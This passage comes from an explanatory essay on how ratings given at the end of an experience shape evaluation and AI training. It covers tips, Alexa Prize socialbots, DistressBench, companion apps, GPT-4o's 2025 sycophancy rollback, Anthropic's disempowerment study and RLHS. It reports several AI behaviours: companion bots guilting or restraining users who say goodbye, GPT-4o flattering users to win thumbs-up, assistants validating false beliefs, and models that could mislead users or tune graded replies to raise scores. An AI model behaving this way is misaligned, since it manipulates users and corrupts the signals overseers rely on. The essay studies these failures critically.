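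The evidence is weaker than it would be from 112 independent students, because students in the same group share a session and influence one another's mood. The reported P value for the whole form (0.008) matches a calculation that treats every student as independent. If a fifth of the variation in scores came from differences between groups, the result would be borderline statistically significant. The teachers could also see which groups had biscuits, and may have enjoyed those sessions more.

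Neither experiment shows that the *ending* matters. The biscuits were available during the session, and the chocolate came after the teaching was over. A test of timing would have to give every group the same treat, some at the start of a session and some at the end. Without such a test, mood is enough to explain the results, with no special role for memory.

A teacher could easily copy the trick for the price of a bag of sweets. But researchers supplied the treats in both studies, so the results don't show how many teachers would do it, or whether those who bring cake to the last class want better ratings or are just being nice. The students were no worse off, as they got free chocolate. The teachers who didn't bring any lose out, and so do the departments that rely on the scores.

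Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Professors with higher student ratings tended to produce better results in their own introductory courses but worse results in the more advanced courses that followed. Students based their ratings on what they could see by the end of the course, before the harm appeared. This doesn't prove that the professors were chasing ratings, but any who were had a reason to teach for the first exam.

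### Sweets with the bill

A tip is a closing rating paid directly to the person being rated. In *Sweetening the Till* (2002), Strohmetz and colleagues had restaurant servers bring some customers chocolate with the bill. In the first experiment, with 92 dining parties, tips averaged 17.8% of the bill with chocolate and 15.1% without.

The second experiment, with 80 parties, varied both the number of sweets and how the server offered them:

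| What each diner received | Average tip |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0% |
| One sweet | 19.6% |
| Two sweets together | 21.6% |
| One sweet, then a second as if on impulse | 23.0% |

Strohmetz and colleagues think reciprocity explains this better than mood does. When the server turned back to offer a second sweet, diners seemed to take it as a personal favour and tipped more in return, although they got no more chocolate than diners who were given two at once. However, each condition had only about 20 parties, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. The server also knew which treatment each table was getting, and may have been warmer to some tables without meaning to.

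Reciprocity and the peak-end rule predict different results. If diners are repaying a favour, a free dish in the middle of the meal might work just as well, provided they remember it when the bill comes. The sweets should also stop working if diners believe every table gets them. If the peak-end rule is responsible, the sweets should work best when they come last, and it shouldn't matter who paid for them or why. Strohmetz and colleagues didn't vary when the sweets arrived, so their results can't show how much the ending itself contributed.

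On a $50 bill, raising the tip from 19% to 23% earns the server an extra $2 for a few cents' worth of chocolate. Servers who know this have a motive to bring sweets, but the experiment can't show whether they act on it, because the experimenters told the servers what to do. A better test would be whether servers bring fewer sweets in restaurants that replace tips with a fixed service charge.

Diners pay about $2 more and get a sweet and a friendly moment. Many would consider this a fair exchange, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the servers neglected the rest of the meal. Diners would be worse off if servers were less attentive earlier in the evening because they knew chocolate would make up for it. To test for this, a researcher would have to record the service throughout the meal as well as the tip.

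## The Alexa Prize: socialbots scored when the conversation ends

Amazon started the Alexa Prize, a competition for universities, in 2017. Each team built a socialbot, a program that makes casual conversation with no task to complete. Members of the public talked to one of the bots through an Alexa speaker, without knowing which team had made it. When they stopped, they gave the bot a single score from 1 to 5, and the teams depended on these scores.

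A socialbot can exploit the end of a conversation only if it can detect that the end has come. It usually can't, because the user may leave after any reply, whereas a server knows a meal is ending when the diners ask for the bill. If the user is equally likely to leave after every turn, extra weight on the last turn gives the bot no incentive to favour one turn over another, just as with randomly timed questions.

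### Tartan's goodbye

In *Tartan* (2018), Larionov, Kaden and colleagues describe Carnegie Mellon University's entry in the second year of the competition. Tartan relied heavily on finite-state machines, which are branching scripts in which the bot says a line, classifies the user's answer and follows the matching branch to the next line. When no script fitted, other programs supplied a reply, for example by searching news headlines or a list of film trivia. The bot's highest rank was fourth.

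The rules required the bot to end the conversation without another word as soon as Amazon's software detected that a user wanted to leave. But users often had trouble leaving, presumably because the software missed less direct requests. The team therefore added a script for such moments. The bot said, "It sounds like you don't want to talk anymore. Would you like to stop?" It then exchanged some pleasantries and ended the conversation.

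Conversations that ended with the script received ratings 11% higher than those that Amazon's software cut off, or about a third of a point higher for a conversation that would otherwise have scored 3.

Larionov and colleagues call the two groups of conversations "otherwise indistinguishable" and conclude that the goodbye caused the difference. They suggest that users' opinions change easily and depend heavily on what happened most recently, and that a pleasant close therefore made the whole conversation seem better than it was. They doubt that such a simple script improved the conversations themselves.

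If they are right, this was a very easy way to raise a score. But the team wrote the script to help people leave and learned about the ratings afterwards, so the case isn't evidence of anyone gaming them. The script took a few seconds of users' time and gave them a working way to end the conversation, whereas some companion apps send goodbye messages meant to keep users talking.

### Did the goodbye cause the higher ratings?

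What the user said determined whether a conversation ended with the script, so the endings were not randomly assigned. Amazon's software was good at recognising blunt commands such as "stop", so people who used them got the abrupt ending, while those who ended the conversation more gently were more likely to reach the script. People who are enjoying a conversation may also end it more gently. If so, they would have given higher ratings even without the script.

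To rule this out, Larionov and colleagues claim that the groups were otherwise indistinguishable, but they don't report what they compared, how many conversations were in each group or how uncertain the 11% is.

The groups may also have differed in their mood before the conversation. Tartan asked users at the start how they were doing, and those in a great mood gave ratings more than 1.4 points higher than those who were unhappy. That gap is far larger than the one associated with the goodbye, but few users were unhappy, about one for every seven who reported a great mood.

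To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that everyone was in one of these two moods, so that one user in eight was unhappy. Suppose also that three quarters of users got the abrupt ending, including every unhappy one. One in six people in that group would then be unhappy, which would lower its average rating by 1.4 / 6, or about 0.23 points. Even this extreme case gives less than a third of a point, so mood at the start probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

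The difference in ratings between the two endings is more likely explained by how the conversations went. Conversations in which the user agreed with the bot at least once had ratings 9% higher than those in which the user disagreed at least once. That gap is nearly as large as the one between the two endings, so a small difference in how well the conversations went would have been enough to produce it.

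The script's question may also have affected which users ended up in each group. Someone who says "stop talking about films" might not want to end the conversation, but Amazon's software could end it anyway. That person would fall into the abrupt group and have a good reason to give a low rating. With the script, the same user could answer no and carry on. Part of the 11% may therefore come from low ratings by people who were cut off by mistake, rather than from users rewarding politeness.

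The comparison may also understate the effect, because some of the people who reached the script had probably already tried to leave and failed. This should have made them less happy with the bot, yet their ratings were higher.

Tartan's other results show why such comparisons need caution. Conversations with a larger share of scripted turns got higher ratings. But when the team made the bot always steer people towards its scripted topics, ratings fell immediately. They recovered after the team gave users more freedom to choose topics.

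The goodbye result is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that a polite close raised the score, let alone by 11%. A randomized test would have been easy. Once users confirmed that they wanted to stop, the bot could have ended a random half of the conversations immediately and added pleasantries to the rest.

### Predicting the rating from half a conversation

Larionov and colleagues looked for the influence of endings in another way, by training a neural network on 15,576 conversations to predict the user's rating from the text. They measured its accuracy by the root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical distance between the predicted and actual ratings, with large misses counting more.

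The error was 1.04 points with the whole conversation, 1.24 with only the second half, and 1.44 with only the first half. They take this as a sign that the last impression matters more than the first.

The network's predictions from the first half were remarkably poor. If users had given each score from 1 to 5 equally often, always guessing 3 would have produced an error of 1.41. The real ratings may have had a different spread, so the comparison is only a guide, but it suggests the network learned little or nothing from the openings. One likely reason, which Larionov and colleagues mention, is that the first half of a conversation was more structured. If most users heard similar greetings and opening questions, those turns can't explain why some gave a 5 and others a 1.

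Their other caveat is more serious. If a user gives up when a conversation breaks down, the breakdown necessarily comes at the end. Suppose a user weighs every turn equally but leaves as soon as the bot says something absurd. The absurd reply will be in the second half and will help to predict a low rating, even though the user gave it no extra weight for coming last. The second half also contains the user's parting words. A remark such as "You are boring" strongly predicts the rating that follows, but it expresses an opinion the user has already formed and doesn't cause the low rating.

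The test therefore shows where the information about the rating is. It can't show how users weigh the turns in their own minds.

### How MILABOT learned from closing scores

Tartan's developers added the goodbye by hand, but MILABOT, a 2017 entry from Montreal, could change its behaviour through training. Larionov and colleagues note that it drew on 22 response models and used reinforcement learning to rank their suggestions. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, Serban and colleagues (2017) tried several ways of training it to choose a response, including one that used the scores real users gave at the end of a conversation.

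To assign credit, Serban and colleagues divided the score equally among the bot's replies, with one exception. If the user's next remark sounded negative, the reply before it got nothing. With R for the score and T for the number of turns,

$$\text{credit for reply } t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user's next remark is negative} \\ R/T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a ten-turn conversation with a score of 4, each reply gets 0.4. If the user answers the third reply with "that's stupid", that reply gets 0 and the other nine still get 0.4.

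The exception adds a little information about how the conversation felt along the way, but it catches a bad reply only when the user complains, so a dull reply that gets an "okay" keeps its full share.

Suppose a bot trained this way also had Tartan's goodbye, and that the goodbye raised a score of 4 by 11%, to 4.44. Every reply in that conversation would earn 0.444 instead of 0.4, including those the user had disliked without saying so. If goodbyes happened at random, this would only add noise to the training. But if some kinds of reply tended to lead to polite exits and others to abrupt ones, the algorithm would favour the first kind, even if users had enjoyed both equally.

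MILABOT's training gave the last reply no more credit than the others, and nothing suggests that the bot learned to save its best material for the end. That would have been difficult because it couldn't predict when the user would leave. A bot could be sure the conversation was ending only once the software had detected a request to stop, and Amazon's rule forbade it to speak after that. The rule may have irritated users who wanted a proper goodbye, but it removed the easiest opportunity to influence the score.

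### Do people who rate conversations favour the late turns?

The best way to find out is to have people rate individual turns as well as the whole conversation. Three studies did this, and their results differ on which turns most affect the overall rating.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, paid crowdworkers to chat with one of four bots. The workers marked each of the bot's replies as engaging, human-like or interesting, or as none of these, and scored the bot from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers estimated how strongly the marks for each turn predicted the final score. Marks for later turns generally predicted it better, which the researchers describe as a possible recency bias.

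Every conversation in this experiment stopped after the bot's sixth reply, so breakdowns did not determine when it ended. This removes the main problem with Tartan's test. But the worker's first message was always "Hi!", so the bot's first replies were mostly greetings and small talk. When other workers chose between two bots' replies turn by turn, the better bot's advantage tended to be small at first and grow later. Early turns may have had little influence on the score because they revealed little about the bot.

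A late reply can also reveal a fault in the whole conversation, such as a contradiction of something the bot said earlier, so a low mark for that reply partly reflects what came before it. The evidence is limited, because each bot received only 68 closing scores on average.

The ending also seems to count for more when people rate conversations with a definite purpose. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, studied 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Five outside readers rated each conversation as if the recommender were a computer system. A successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall rating more than earlier turns did. About 11% of the readers' written explanations mentioned late success, such as a good film "at the very end".

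The readers also rated 64% of the conversations they considered inefficient as satisfactory overall. A conversation was inefficient if the recommender failed to make a suitable suggestion within the first three exchanges. This resembles duration neglect, but a reader can reasonably care more about finding a good film than finding it quickly, and a successful final suggestion means the person got what they had asked for. The study was also small, and its participants were reading someone else's conversations and rated only three turns from each, which the researchers had picked by hand.

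Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found the opposite pattern. Over 45 days, 51 users at a university brought their own questions to 25 people who acted as search assistants and looked up the answers online. Users rated each turn and then the whole conversation. The researchers used a weighted average of the turn ratings to predict which of two conversations the same user had liked better. The predictions were most accurate when early turns had more weight.

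The weights made little difference, however. An ordinary average of the users' own turn ratings picked the right conversation 86.6% of the time, and letting the weights vary with position raised this to 87.8%. Like the weekly surveys of mood, this suggests that most of the predictive accuracy comes from the average and that position adds a little.

The procedure may have encouraged users to rely on that average, because they had to go back and score every turn before scoring the whole conversation. Chu and colleagues suspect that users based the final rating on the turn scores they had just given. Someone who reviews each turn relies much less on memory than someone asked aloud for a score as the conversation closes.

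These results are consistent if the important turns are those in which the bot does its main job. A search assistant usually gets the main question first, so a poor first answer matters a lot, and later turns deal with details. In Chu and colleagues' data, satisfactory conversations had only about three replies, so the first was a large part of the conversation. A film recommender may have to learn someone's tastes before it can make a good suggestion, so its success comes near the end. A socialbot conversation starts with greetings and gets interesting later.

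On this reading, none of the three studies clearly shows that people give a turn extra weight because of its position. To test that, a researcher would have to put the same good and bad replies in different orders, as the garage-sale experiments did with valuable items. This is difficult in a real conversation because each reply depends on what came before.

### How evaluators score conversations now

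These studies are from an earlier period, and their results may not describe how people rate today's assistants. The largest bot that Smith and colleagues tested had 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and in the other two studies humans played the system. Developers can now also have a language model do the rating, and a program that can read the entire transcript doesn't have to rely on fading memory. The behavior it rewards depends largely on which turns developers instruct it to grade.

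Work from 2025 and 2026 has no single convention for this. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* scores each reply separately, because a rating of the whole conversation can hide the few turns that matter most to the user. A language model reads a summary of a user's past ratings and predicts how that user would score a new reply. Across 6,474 replies, its predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with the users' own scores. This was better than the alternatives tested, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, so the method is a poor substitute for asking the user.

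Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, tracked user satisfaction through a sample of 378 real conversations about programming. They found that satisfaction falls as conversations get longer and users spend more of their time getting errors corrected. The last turn of such a conversation is a poor sample of the whole. A final score might mostly reflect frustration with the last few corrections, or relief that the code finally works, rather than the useful work done earlier.

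At the other extreme, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) grades only the final reply. It tests how language models respond to people in suicidal crisis or other severe distress. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 simulated conversations, 419 of which have more than one turn, and the model being tested writes all the replies. Each conversation has its own checklist, with items such as recognising the person's distress or naming a crisis service. A panel of three language models reads the whole conversation but checks only the last reply against the list.

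In the earlier model of the verdict, this amounts to setting w, the extra weight on the ending, to 1. Rein and colleagues chose this rule because, they argue, users experience the reply they receive, and something a model said earlier and then abandoned does not help them.

But the user received the earlier replies too. If the second reply gives the number of a crisis line, the number is still on the screen after the third. Rein and colleagues examined a sample of conversations in which models had recognised the crisis but left out some of the recommended help. In 21% of those with several turns, the model had offered a route to human help earlier but left it out of the final reply. Repeating the offer may well be good practice in a crisis, but a user who already has the number is better off than one who never got it.

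The rule is harder to defend for harmful advice. Under the panel's instructions, a model counts as harmless if its final reply contains no harmful instructions, so it could give dangerous advice in its first reply and still pass that item.

Rein and colleagues also measured an alternative that gives credit for anything useful the model says at any turn, but counts it as harmless only if every reply is. They compared both rules with clinicians' judgments on 1,500 checklist items:

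| | Final reply only | Credit at any turn |
|---|---|---|
| Same judgment as the clinicians | 91.2% | 83.2% |
| Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa; 1 is perfect) | 0.810 | 0.612 |

Switching to the alternative changed 202 of the panel's 1,500 judgments, 193 of them in the model's favour. Rein and colleagues point out that they had instructed the clinicians to grade the final reply. The comparison with the clinicians, which seems to support the final-reply rule, therefore shows only that the panel applied the same rule as they did. It can't show which rule better reflects how well the model helped the person.

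A developer who trained a model on conversations like these could teach it to concentrate on the graded reply. Of the 419 conversations with several turns, 416 have exactly three, so the model could predict when the graded reply was coming, whereas a socialbot can't predict when its user will leave. Rein and colleagues make such training less likely by not licensing the benchmark for it and by keeping half of the conversations private. They report no sign that any model has learned to do this.

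Grading every reply would remove that incentive, but only if raters can agree on the grades. Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians to judge the safety of 492 separate replies, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa of about 0.03). Their agreement on the final-reply checklists for the same conversations was much higher (kappa of 0.64). This may be partly because they rated the separate replies on a three-point safety scale, without a list of specific things to look for. The researchers dropped the per-turn ratings from their results.

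## Companion apps and chat assistants: goodbyes, approval and later regret

Users of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, sometimes say goodbye before leaving, which signals that the conversation is about to end. Alexa socialbots rarely got such a signal. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched past conversations for 60 common ways of signing off and found at least one in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations from two newer systems. Users who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

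After a user says goodbye, the program's next reply will probably be its last. A company that wanted high closing ratings would use that reply to leave a good impression, as Tartan's script may have done by accident. Most companion apps make their money in other ways, and many of their replies to a goodbye do something quite different.

### Replies to 1,200 goodbyes

De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times with each app, and two people sorted the replies.

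Five of the apps sometimes tried to stop the user from leaving. The researchers identified six tactics, and some replies used more than one:

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Claiming that the departure will hurt the companion | 21% |
| Pressing the user to answer a question | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% |
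| Describing physical restraint, or refusing permission to leave | 13% |
| Carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye | 3% |

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Across the five apps, that is 374 of 1,000 replies, or 37%. (The paper's abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match these counts.) Flourish, a wellness app, never used them.

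De Freitas and colleagues argue that companies exploit goodbyes because they earn more when people stay longer. The five apps sell subscriptions or extras, and three of them (Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie) show advertisements, whereas Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no extras at the time. This pattern fits a financial motive but doesn't establish one. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though it shows advertisements. Users also create many of the characters on some of these apps, and may have written some of them to be possessive. Comparing one app before and after a change in how it earns money or trains its model would provide better evidence.

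### Longer conversations and worse endings

To find out whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Everyone then sent a farewell and received one of six replies, chosen at random. After that, they could press a button to leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for the extra time but hadn't told them they would.

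In another experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell and one of the replies, without having a conversation first. They then rated, among other things, how much they would want to stop using the app. The table combines the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
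| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking. De Freitas and colleagues report up to a 14-fold increase in engagement, but that multiple is large partly because people who received a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing afterwards. The most effective reply, the promise of one more thing, added 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation, or about 9%.

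Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing, while anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. About three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, including one who reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

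These participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so they may have been less determined to leave than someone who needed to be somewhere. They also had no history with Jessie. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, but neither is much like months with the same companion.

The most needy and coercive replies made people much keener to quit the app. Promising one more thing and complaining that the user was leaving early did not, although people recognised both tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The neutral reply was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have made the others look better by comparison.

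Some participants discussed the Jessie experiment on Reddit afterwards. One described the chatbot as "suddenly possessive and clingy", and another compared it with an abusive former partner. They were talking mainly about the last line of a 15-minute conversation, as the peak-end rule would predict. But people are unlikely to post about an ordinary goodbye, so these posts are only anecdotal evidence.

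A company that earns money from the time users spend on its app therefore has a reason to prolong the ending of a conversation even if this makes it less pleasant, while one that depends on closing ratings has a reason to make the ending pleasant. For example, suppose that in the earlier model of the verdict the ending has an extra weight of 0.2, and the plea "I need you" makes it feel five points worse on a ten-point scale. The plea would then add 26 seconds to the conversation but lower the closing score by at least a point.

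A closing score could therefore discourage the cruder tactics, but it might not discourage the promise of one more thing, which kept people longest without making them want to quit. De Freitas and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate a whole conversation, so their results can't settle this. They also can't show how much harm the tactics do over time. One unwanted minute does little harm, but a lonely person who talks to a companion every night may be kept on for an extra minute hundreds of times a year.

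### Thumbs as a reward: the GPT-4o update

General assistants such as ChatGPT collect approval directly, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

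OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

During training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

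An invented example shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 8 and a flattering one at 6, while the thumbs data score them at 5 and 9. If the thumbs data make up a share v of the total reward, then

$$\text{honest reply} = 8 - 3v, \qquad \text{flattering reply} = 6 + 3v$$

The flattering reply scores higher overall when v is above one third. The main signal still gives the honest reply a higher score, by the same margin as before, but its weight is too small to determine the overall result.

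OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to decide whether the update was ready. Before a release, it gives the new model to a small number of users and compares measures such as their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they use the product. The results looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and had no test for sycophancy that might have supported their concerns. The user tests were poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because a model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval.

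OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as feedback on ChatGPT's responses, so each one rates a single reply rather than a whole session. Praise in the third reply can earn as much reward as praise in the last. Per-turn ratings therefore risk rewarding a chatbot for pleasing the user at every step, which is different from gaming the end of a conversation.

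The case comes closer than most to showing that a deployed model changed because of users' ratings. But the evidence is OpenAI's own diagnosis, made while it was still investigating. The same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says each change may have contributed. Restoring the old model removed all the changes at once, so to isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without them.

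In its first statement, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That requires learning how things turned out, whether by asking people later or by simulating the outcomes, as some researchers have tried.

### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Anthropic has looked for signs of such outcomes in conversations with its assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that could lead people to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that isn't their own, or act against their values. They describe such conversations as having "disempowerment potential". For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that relatives are spying on them, declare a partner "toxic", or write every message in someone's courtship.

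The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

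To see how people felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 more that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms than to rated conversations overall. The pattern held across different subjects, so it doesn't simply reflect people giving higher ratings when they talk about their personal lives.

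It may still reflect who these users are. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" and hears "no" may be easier to please than someone with broken code, whatever the assistant says. To measure the effect of validation, a researcher would have to give similar users different replies to the same question. Sharma and colleagues also say these thumbs ratings apply to whole conversations rather than single replies, so researchers can't tell from the data which reply led to the approval.

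The timing of a rating could matter, however. In most of the patterns involving distorted beliefs, the risk grew during the conversation as the user made bolder claims and Claude confirmed them. A rating requested at the end would therefore come when the validation was strongest. For moral judgements and actions, the risk usually stayed steady.

The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened:

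- **False beliefs.** About 0.048% of the December conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. Most still believed it, and conversations of this kind had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.
- **Actions.** About 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Many had sent a message that Claude wrote to a partner, a former partner or a relative, and then regretted it. "It wasn't me," some said. These conversations got a much lower share of thumbs-up than average.
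- **Moral judgements.** Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases in the December sample. Those in the rated sample also had low approval.

The low ratings for harmful actions result partly from how the researchers defined the category, so they don't establish that approval falls once people see the consequences. The researchers often identified harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret, and someone who has just told Claude "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because they show that people can still approve even when they have acted on a mistake.

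The figures also leave out anyone who regretted following Claude's advice but never returned to the conversation to say so. Any thumbs-up that person had already given would still count as a sign of success.

Higher approval doesn't automatically lead a model to behave this way. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model choose the best reply from larger and larger groups. As the groups grew, replies that took over the user's judgement became neither much more nor much less common among its choices. They should have become more common if the reward model had favoured them.

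The reward model did not reproduce the bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, perhaps because its training also took honesty and harm into account. But it did not reliably correct the problem either. The programs that graded the replies were noisy, which could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

### Personal advice after two or three weeks

A trial that contacts everyone later doesn't depend on people returning to complain. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about a hobby. About 95% completed a second survey two to three weeks later.

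Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby and received suggestions about it. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as minor suggestions. But they don't necessarily follow advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly.

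Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being before the conversation, immediately afterwards and at the second survey, with a score combining ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep and anxiety. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). By the second survey, the gap had shrunk to 0.02 and could easily have been chance. Neither kind of conversation produced a lasting improvement.

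The timing of the measurement thus changed which conversation looked better. A chatbot rewarded for how people feel at the end of a conversation would score higher by steering them away from their problems and towards their hobbies. If the reward depended on how they felt weeks later, it would favour neither subject. A chatbot rewarded this way might still fail someone who needed practical help, since advice can be useful without making a person happier.

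The second survey also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Average answers were similar whether people had discussed a problem or a hobby. In both groups, those who said they had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale. They also reported larger gains in well-being, but participants chose whether to follow the advice, and people who are ready to make changes may feel better anyway.

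Giving GPT-4o personal details about the user slightly raised the share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Well-being at the second survey was also slightly higher than with impersonal advice, by 0.05, but people who received personalised advice were no better off than those who had talked about hobbies.

These results don't reveal much about serious regret, because a filter replaced any reply that looked harmful before the participant saw it, and each person had only one short conversation. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the second survey. The rate was much the same in the hobby group, so the advice probably wasn't the cause.

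Immediately after the conversation, participants in the trial rated its quality and said how likely they were to recommend the chatbot. Comparing those answers with their well-being, measured weeks later, would test more directly how well end-of-conversation ratings predict lasting benefit.

### Ratings for a whole session

At least one current AI product collects ratings of whole sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes shows users the question "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, answering records only the rating. Anthropic may then ask separately to look at the transcript. It says it cannot use the ratings, or any transcripts shared this way, to train its models.

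If the company keeps to this policy, Claude can't learn from these scores to improve its endings. Session scores could still shape a product without training. A company might test two versions of an assistant and release the one with the higher average, much as OpenAI relied on favourable user tests before releasing its GPT-4o update. A version that happened to end conversations more pleasantly could be chosen even though it was never trained to raise the score. Healy and Lenz raised the same concern about elections. Anthropic calls the survey a "simple product satisfaction metric" and doesn't say that it chooses between versions this way.

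None of these cases shows that a deployed model trained on session scores has learned to improve its endings at the expense of the rest of the conversation. The companion apps manipulate endings, but the evidence links this to time spent rather than ratings. GPT-4o's training used ratings of single replies, not whole sessions. Claude Code collects session ratings, but Anthropic rules out training on them.

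The Jessie experiment comes close to the missing test of how far one closing message moves the score for a whole conversation. De Freitas and colleagues changed only the reply to the goodbye, after a live conversation whose earlier turns did not depend on which reply the participant would get, but they did not ask for a score for the whole conversation. To test the effect on training, a developer could train two copies of a model, one on scores given at the end and the other on scores requested after randomly chosen turns. If only the first copy developed better endings and worse middles, training on closing scores would be the likely cause.

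## Rating after the consequences: reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation

If a user asks a chatbot which television to buy and rates the conversation as it ends, they have to guess how the purchase will turn out, mostly from what the chatbot told them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this guess is a weak point in RLHF, because a model can earn a higher rating by making the user too optimistic. A user who expects too much is then likely to buy the wrong thing.

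In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater gives a rating after seeing what the advice led to. A program simulates these consequences, because real ones take time to arrive and it would be hard to justify exposing people to bad advice just to collect training data.

### From advice to outcome

The method has five steps:

1. The assistant talks with a user, who may be a person or a language model playing one.
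2. The user decides what to do, such as buying one of three televisions.
3. A world model, meaning a program that predicts how events unfold, supplies the result. In the simplest case it reports whether the television has the feature the user needed.
4. The rater judges the assistant with both the conversation and the result in view.
5. A standard training algorithm adjusts the assistant towards behaviour that earns better judgements.

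Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step.

To state the argument formally, suppose the conversation ends at time k and the user then acts for a further N steps. Their utility is

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t r_t$$

where r_t is how good step t is for the user and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Someone who gives a rating at time k can only estimate U from their own beliefs, which the conversation has shaped. Liang and colleagues call this estimate the foresight value. The expected hindsight value is the same estimate made from the world model's beliefs instead.

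Suppose that buying a television with the right feature is worth 1, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. A chatbot persuades a user that a television has a 90% chance of having the feature, when the real chance is 20%. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the world model uses the real chance, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A more honest chatbot would have led the user to buy nothing, which is worth 0 on either measure. The misleading chatbot is therefore rated higher than the more honest one when ratings are based on foresight, but lower when they are based on hindsight.

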